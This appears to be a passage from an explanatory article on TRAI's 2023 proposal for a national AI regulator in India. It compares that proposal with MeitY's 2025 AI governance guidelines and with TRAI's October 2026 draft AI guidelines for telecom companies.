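In its third chapter, TRAI returned to DoT's original question about telecom networks. It left one part, spectrum management, to a separate consultation (3.22). It gave most of the other telecom tasks to DoT, which could start on them without waiting for AIDAI.

| Measure | Who was to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Real-time checks on how many SIMs each customer holds | DoT and the mobile operators |
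| AI tools to warn of attacks on networks | DoT's Telecom Security Operation Centre |
| AI analysis of customer complaints | Operators would send the data to DoT's Public Grievance Unit |
| Machine detection of spam | Operators, on TRAI's orders |
| Development of AI for telecom and broadcasting | DoT, with research institutes and others |
| An AI centre of excellence in every state and union territory | No body named |
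| Review of India's needs for AI computing | AIDAI |
| Accreditation of laboratories that test AI | DoT's Telecom Engineering Centre, with AIDAI coordinating |
| Study of the shortage of AI skills | A committee of DoT, MeitY, the Ministry of Education and others |
| Courses on the ethical use of AI | DoT's training institute for officials; education bodies, at DoT's request, for students |
| Competitions, and rewards for finding flaws in AI products | DoT, through a scheme for start-ups |

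The SIM checks were a response to fraud. DoT already used a facial recognition system called ASTRA to find SIMs obtained with fake documents, but it relied on records that operators sent once a month. Between submissions, fraudsters could collect many SIMs and use them for spam and scams. TRAI wanted DoT and the operators to check each customer's running total of SIMs, across all companies and regions, against the legal limit (3.18).

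To detect spam, TRAI wanted software to monitor messages that individuals send in bulk for suspicious patterns, known spam "signatures" and senders with a bad reputation (3.24 and 3.25). It asked the government to amend the Indian Telegraph Act, the rules under it and the operators' licences so that TRAI could order operators to do this continuously. Parliament passed a law to replace the Telegraph Act in December 2023, so any new power would have to come under that law.

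Both measures could prevent a lot of fraud, but TRAI did not apply its own risk framework to either. It had listed facial recognition among the systems that need strict compliance (2.84), and a false match could leave an honest customer without phone service. It had also warned about governments using AI to go through people's text messages (2.63). Yet it set no limits on how long operators could keep the results of message monitoring or who could see them, and it proposed no way for customers to challenge a mistake.

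The government's 2023–24 budget had provided for three centres of excellence at leading educational institutions. TRAI wanted to expand this to at least one in each of the 36 states and union territories, with computing power and datasets that start-ups and researchers could use (3.67). One centre would run a shared website listing the facilities and fees. TRAI gave no estimate of the cost and did not discuss whether every state and territory had enough specialists to staff a centre.

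TRAI's advice on computing was less detailed. India's National Supercomputing Mission had installed 11 systems with a combined capacity of just over 20 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The plan was for 24 facilities and 64 petaflops. TRAI accepted NITI Aayog's point that AI needs different equipment from ordinary supercomputing (3.58), but left AIDAI to assess the requirements. Start-ups short of computing power would therefore have to wait for Parliament to create AIDAI.

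Many respondents thought it too early to accredit AI products, and one feared that accreditation would keep start-ups out of the market. Another suggested an optional quality mark like the ISI mark on Indian consumer goods (3.91 and 3.92). TRAI chose the Telecom Engineering Centre to accredit the testing laboratories because it already certified telecom equipment. That experience is much less useful for an AI tool that reads X-rays than for one that manages a mobile network. For fields outside telecom, TRAI wanted the sector's own regulator to help design the scheme (3.104).

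TRAI cited a NASSCOM estimate that India would need more than a million data science and AI professionals by 2026, and that the gap between demand and supply was about 51% (3.81). The proposed committee would study the shortage and suggest training, including for people whose jobs AI might change. TRAI also wanted compulsory courses on the ethical use of AI at all technical institutes and for all government employees, with similar teaching in schools (3.87 and 3.88). The courses for officials could be especially useful, because many officials would be buying or using the systems that TRAI considered high-risk.

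### A global agency for AI

TRAI recommended that India work with other governments to form a global agency for the "development, standardization and responsible use of AI" (2.133). It reasoned that AI products cross borders, so no country's rules can work in isolation (2.99). It also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model in June 2023. He described that agency as a case of the world deciding to put "some guard rails" around a "very dangerous technology" (2.98).

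The comparison is loose because the atomic agency sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. TRAI suggested no inspections and no limits on dangerous systems, so its agency would be more like a standards body. Nuclear material is also easier to track than a trained model, which people can copy like any other file. An AI inspectorate might instead monitor the specialised chips used for training, but TRAI did not discuss this. Altman's comparison was about extreme danger, while TRAI saw no need for separate rules in India on the large models that companies such as OpenAI build.

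UNESCO's members had already adopted a standard on AI ethics in 2021, and in 2023 India was chairing the council of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments and experts. TRAI praised these international efforts but thought countries' different priorities and interests stood in the way of a consensus (2.98). The same differences would make it hard to agree on a new agency.

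## How the proposal was received and what India did instead

The government did not follow TRAI's proposal. In MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a committee advised against a separate AI law for now and left enforcement to existing regulators. In October 2026, TRAI issued draft AI guidelines for telecom companies only.

### Early responses

In July 2023, Telangana Today's *TRAI moots setting up of statutory authority* opened with TRAI's call for the government to act immediately. A law firm's commentary on the legal directory Legal 500 described the plan as a "comprehensive framework for the regulation of AI in India", with AIDAI as an independent statutory body.

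Reliance Jio argued in its 2022 comments that the government should first form an advisory body to develop principles for high-risk AI. Only then should TRAI consider making recommendations, even on AI in telecom. TRAI made its recommendations without waiting for this, and they covered every sector.

Jio's argument was reasonable, because a regulator that writes rules before a national policy exists may have to rewrite them. But the wait would have been long, since the national guidelines came out three years and a day after the date on Jio's comments.

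### Two years under review

In August 2025 TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said that the government was still reviewing the recommendations, according to *TRAI's AI recommendations under government review*. He was speaking to the news agency ANI at an event in New Delhi, NewKerala reported. The host was Broadband India Forum, an industry association that had responded to TRAI's 2022 consultation. He added that MeitY was working with research institutions on ways to test whether AI systems are reliable. Those projects could help a regulator if India decides to create one.

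The government had no deadline, so it could leave the proposal pending while it made policy through other bodies. In 2023 it had set up an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser, its most senior science official. A sub-committee wrote draft guidelines, which MeitY published in January 2025 and which drew more than 2,500 submissions. That July, MeitY appointed a committee to write the final version, with a member from DoT but none from TRAI. By the time Lahoti spoke, the choice between a new regulator and the existing ones was largely up to that committee.

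### What the government did in the meantime

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. It generally requires consent for the use of personal data and provides for a Data Protection Board to investigate misuse, the kind of separate privacy regulator TRAI had counted on. More than two years later, the MeitY committee noted that the Act's rules were still pending and that it was unclear how far developers could train models on personal data that people had made public.

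In March 2024 MeitY told online platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. It dropped the requirement about two weeks later. The reversal suggests that the ministry was reluctant to approve AI products in advance.

The government moved faster on computing. TRAI had wanted AIDAI to assess the country's computing needs, but the government's IndiaAI Mission went ahead without a regulator. By the end of August 2025, it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, at subsidised rates. It also runs AIKosh, a platform for sharing datasets and models. AIKosh grew from 1,500 datasets at that point to more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, PIB.

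AIKosh does part of what TRAI wanted a data authority to do, and contributors control who uses their data. The committee still thought the government should offer public bodies and companies incentives to contribute. TRAI had also noted that organisations with useful data have little reason to share it.

The Mission also includes an AI Safety Institute, which does research, tests systems and drafts standards. Its suggested functions are technical and advisory. It could find that a lending model discriminates, but it would be up to the Reserve Bank to act on the finding.

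### When the guidelines came out, and their status

MeitY issued the national guidelines on 5 November 2025, as the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025) noted that month. News reports of October 2026, including Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), date them to February 2026. The February date seems to come from a second launch, since PIB described the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", a conference India hosted.

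The title "guidelines" also makes the document sound more official than it was at first. Rahul Matthan, a lawyer on the committee, explained that the document contained the committee's recommendations and that the government would decide how to carry them out (Matthan (2025), in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*). By October 2026 the government was treating the guidelines as policy. An official statement gave the purpose of TRAI's draft as "consistent and responsible implementation" of the guidelines in telecom.

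### Why the committee saw no need for a new law

The committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of the risks if regulators enforced them promptly. An annexe matches harms to statutes. The criminal code and the Information Technology Act cover impersonation with deepfakes, for example, and the Consumer Protection Act covers misleading claims about an AI service. The committee concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed".

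It also called for an urgent review of where the law falls short. One example was the ban on prenatal sex selection, which someone could evade with AI that reads scans. NASSCOM and DSCI had asked for something similar in 2022, and a review is a better basis for identifying gaps than TRAI's general claim about them. But the committee reached its conclusion about a new law before anyone had completed the review.

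For discrimination by recruitment software, the annexe lists laws on disability, transgender people, wages and caste atrocities. These laws help only if a rejected applicant can find out that the software discriminated. The committee asked companies to publish transparency reports voluntarily, whereas TRAI's 2023 scheme would have legally required explanations for high-risk uses. Hiring also has no equivalent of the Reserve Bank to investigate complaints, and the committee's illustrative list of responsible institutions omits the labour ministry. TRAI's argument for a cross-sector regulator is therefore much stronger for hiring than for banking.

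The committee and TRAI largely agreed on other points. Both wanted to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology, with more safeguards where the risk is higher. The committee expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured, and it listed new laws among its long-term options.

The committee wanted India to develop its own risk categories from evidence of actual harm, and did not sort uses into tiers. Part of that evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. TRAI had cited no Indian cases of harm, so the database would fill a gap. It would be less useful for rare disasters, because the evidence would arrive only after one had happened. The committee did list loss of control over AI among the risks, and recommended requiring human oversight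 in sensitive sectors that run critical infrastructure.

### The AI Governance Group and AIDAI

The committee acknowledged the "absence of a nodal regulator for emerging technologies". To address this, it proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate India's existing ministries and regulators. The group would have much less authority than Sharma (2025) implied by calling it a "new apex agency" in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled*.

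| | AIDAI, as TRAI proposed it | AI Governance Group, as the committee proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute | A permanent inter-agency body, with no statute requested |
| Main task | Make regulations on AI for all sectors | Coordinate policy, review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines |
| Enforcement | AIDAI would recommend a framework | Ministries and sector regulators |
| Leadership | Not specified | The Principal Scientific Adviser |
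| Members | Not specified | Five ministries and departments, NITI Aayog, and regulators including TRAI, the Reserve Bank and SEBI |
| Outside advice | Multi Stakeholder Body of up to 16, with four seats for industry | Technology & Policy Expert Committee, which MeitY would set up |

The Group handles disagreements between regulators better than TRAI's plan, which left open whether AIDAI or the Reserve Bank would prevail. The Reserve Bank would have a seat in the Group and keep its powers over banks. TRAI would also have a seat, as one of several regulators.

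The Group would be a weaker check on the government than AIDAI would have been. A government adviser would chair it, and the Home Ministry would be a member while also being responsible for AI in its own field, which includes policing. AIDAI would have had to consult the public on its decisions, but the committee did not require this of the Group. The committee also did not reserve seats for consumers on the expert committee, whose members would come from fields such as engineering, law, public administration and national security.

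In February 2026 PIB still listed setting up the Group and its expert committee among the short-term tasks.

### TRAI returns to telecom

By then TRAI was narrowing its attention to the companies it already regulated. At its event on AI in telecom, operators and suppliers described using AI to predict equipment faults and detect fraud, and a TRAI member chaired a session on responsible use (TRAI, 2026). That January Lahoti called for regulatory oversight of high-risk uses and self-regulation for low-risk ones, according to Vision IAS's *AI regulation in India should follow risk-based approach* (2026).

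Lahoti was more specific at a COAI event in September, where he urged companies to assess risks, test models before deployment, log decisions and keep people in charge of high-impact systems. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) also reported his warning that fraud detection can wrongly mark legitimate customers as harmful, so it needs suitable thresholds and a way to review decisions. TRAI's 2023 recommendation to monitor continuously for spam did not include these safeguards.

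TRAI published its draft on 30 October 2026. It would apply to telecom service providers and to companies that build or run networks, if they use AI or plan to. EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) set out the main duties:

- The company's board, or an equivalent body, approves an AI policy, and the company reviews it at least once each financial year.
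- The policy classes each system as high, medium or low risk, according to its importance to the network, its effect on operations and finances, and its possible effect on consumers.
- A designated officer approves each system before use. The company also carries out validation, conformity and impact assessments before it deploys or changes a system.
- A senior executive leads an AI Governance and Safety Committee.
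- The company records and investigates every AI incident, and reports those of critical or high severity to TRAI.
- The company answers for the results of its AI, including systems that it bought from a vendor.

The draft also provides for two central databases, one for AI incidents and one for harm to telecom users and how companies resolved it.

In examples given by The New Indian Express, software that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area, while a chatbot for routine questions might fall into a lower risk class (Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). Kumar also reported that the new committee would review a company's AI systems at least once a year and make sure the company corrected any problems.

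The draft lets companies classify their own systems, but they would have less reason to choose a lower class because every system needs approval. They could also be tempted to underrate the severity of a failure, since they would have to tell TRAI only about sufficiently serious ones. The database of harm to users could expose some under-reporting if customers know AI was involved in their problem. TRAI has not yet specified how quickly companies must report, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*.

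The rule on vendors may matter most in practice. Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026) described operators as "directly answerable" for AI they buy. This is sensible because a customer who loses service has a contract with the operator and usually none with the software supplier. The operator can also demand test results and access to records before it buys. But a small operator will have less bargaining power than Jio, and even a large one may be unable to inspect a model it licenses from abroad.

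In *TRAI Proposes AI Guidelines for Telecom Operators*, Baburajan (2026) expected that companies might have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, security and training. TRAI did not estimate these costs. It asked for comments by 27 November 2026 and set no date for a final decision.

### How the 2026 draft differs from the 2023 proposal

| | 2023 recommendations | 2026 draft guidelines |
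|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in every sector | AI in telecom networks and services |
| Author of the rules | AIDAI | TRAI |
| Risk classes | Three in the text, two in the matrix | Three |
| Who classifies a system | Not specified | The company |
| Before use | Mandatory requirements for high-risk uses | Assessments and internal approval for every system |
| Accountability | High-risk uses only | Every system, including vendors' |
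| When something goes wrong | AIDAI would monitor AI applications | Companies investigate, and report serious incidents to TRAI |
| Legal force | Advice to the government, which would need a statute to carry it out | Guidelines from the companies' own regulator |

The draft is much narrower than the 2023 proposal, but it is stronger in several ways. A telecom company would have to test and approve even a billing chatbot, and would be responsible if it wrongly refused a refund. Under the 2023 matrix, such a chatbot would have had to meet only a transparency requirement. TRAI has also replaced the vague duty to promote "inclusive growth" with requirements that an inspector could check, such as board approval of a policy.

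A company could still do all the paperwork and run a bad system, because its own officer would approve each system and TRAI would not have to review any of them before launch. The national guidelines discourage compliance-heavy requirements such as mandatory approvals "unless deemed necessary", so TRAI probably had little choice about this. Internal approval would still give TRAI a named person to question afterwards.

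The draft lists duties, but it is unclear how far they would be legally binding. TRAI calls them "guidelines", and the EconoTimes account mentions no penalties. TRAI's existing powers over telecom companies may let it make at least some of the requirements binding without a new Act, which it could not have done for banks or hospitals.

### Did the 2023 proposal influence what came later?

The national guidelines do not cite TRAI's recommendations in their main text. The committee credited its seven principles to a Reserve Bank committee that reported in August 2025 on AI in finance. The resemblance to TRAI's principles has a simpler explanation in a shared source, the OECD's principles. TRAI had used them, and the January 2025 draft drew largely on them, according to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*. Grading rules by risk was also a common idea by then, and NITI Aayog had proposed it in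 India before TRAI did.

TRAI's 2026 draft is closer to the Reserve Bank committee's report than to TRAI's own earlier plan. According to MeitY's summary, the committee recommended board-approved AI policies, oversight of vendors, annual reviews and a tiered system for reporting AI failures. TRAI's draft has counterparts to all four. DoT's Telecommunication Engineering Centre had also published a draft standard for a database of AI incidents in telecom. TRAI may have borrowed from either, although the similarities alone do not prove it.

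Digital Watch's *Trusted Connections*, a summary of a panel on AI in telecom, cites the 2023 document as a tiered approach that fits the national principles. It describes the tiers as self-regulation for low-risk uses and stricter obligations for high-risk ones. That is closer to what Lahoti said in January 2026 than to the 2023 matrix, which did not leave low-risk uses entirely to the companies. The citation shows that the risk tiers remained part of the discussion in telecom, but does not show that they shaped government policy.
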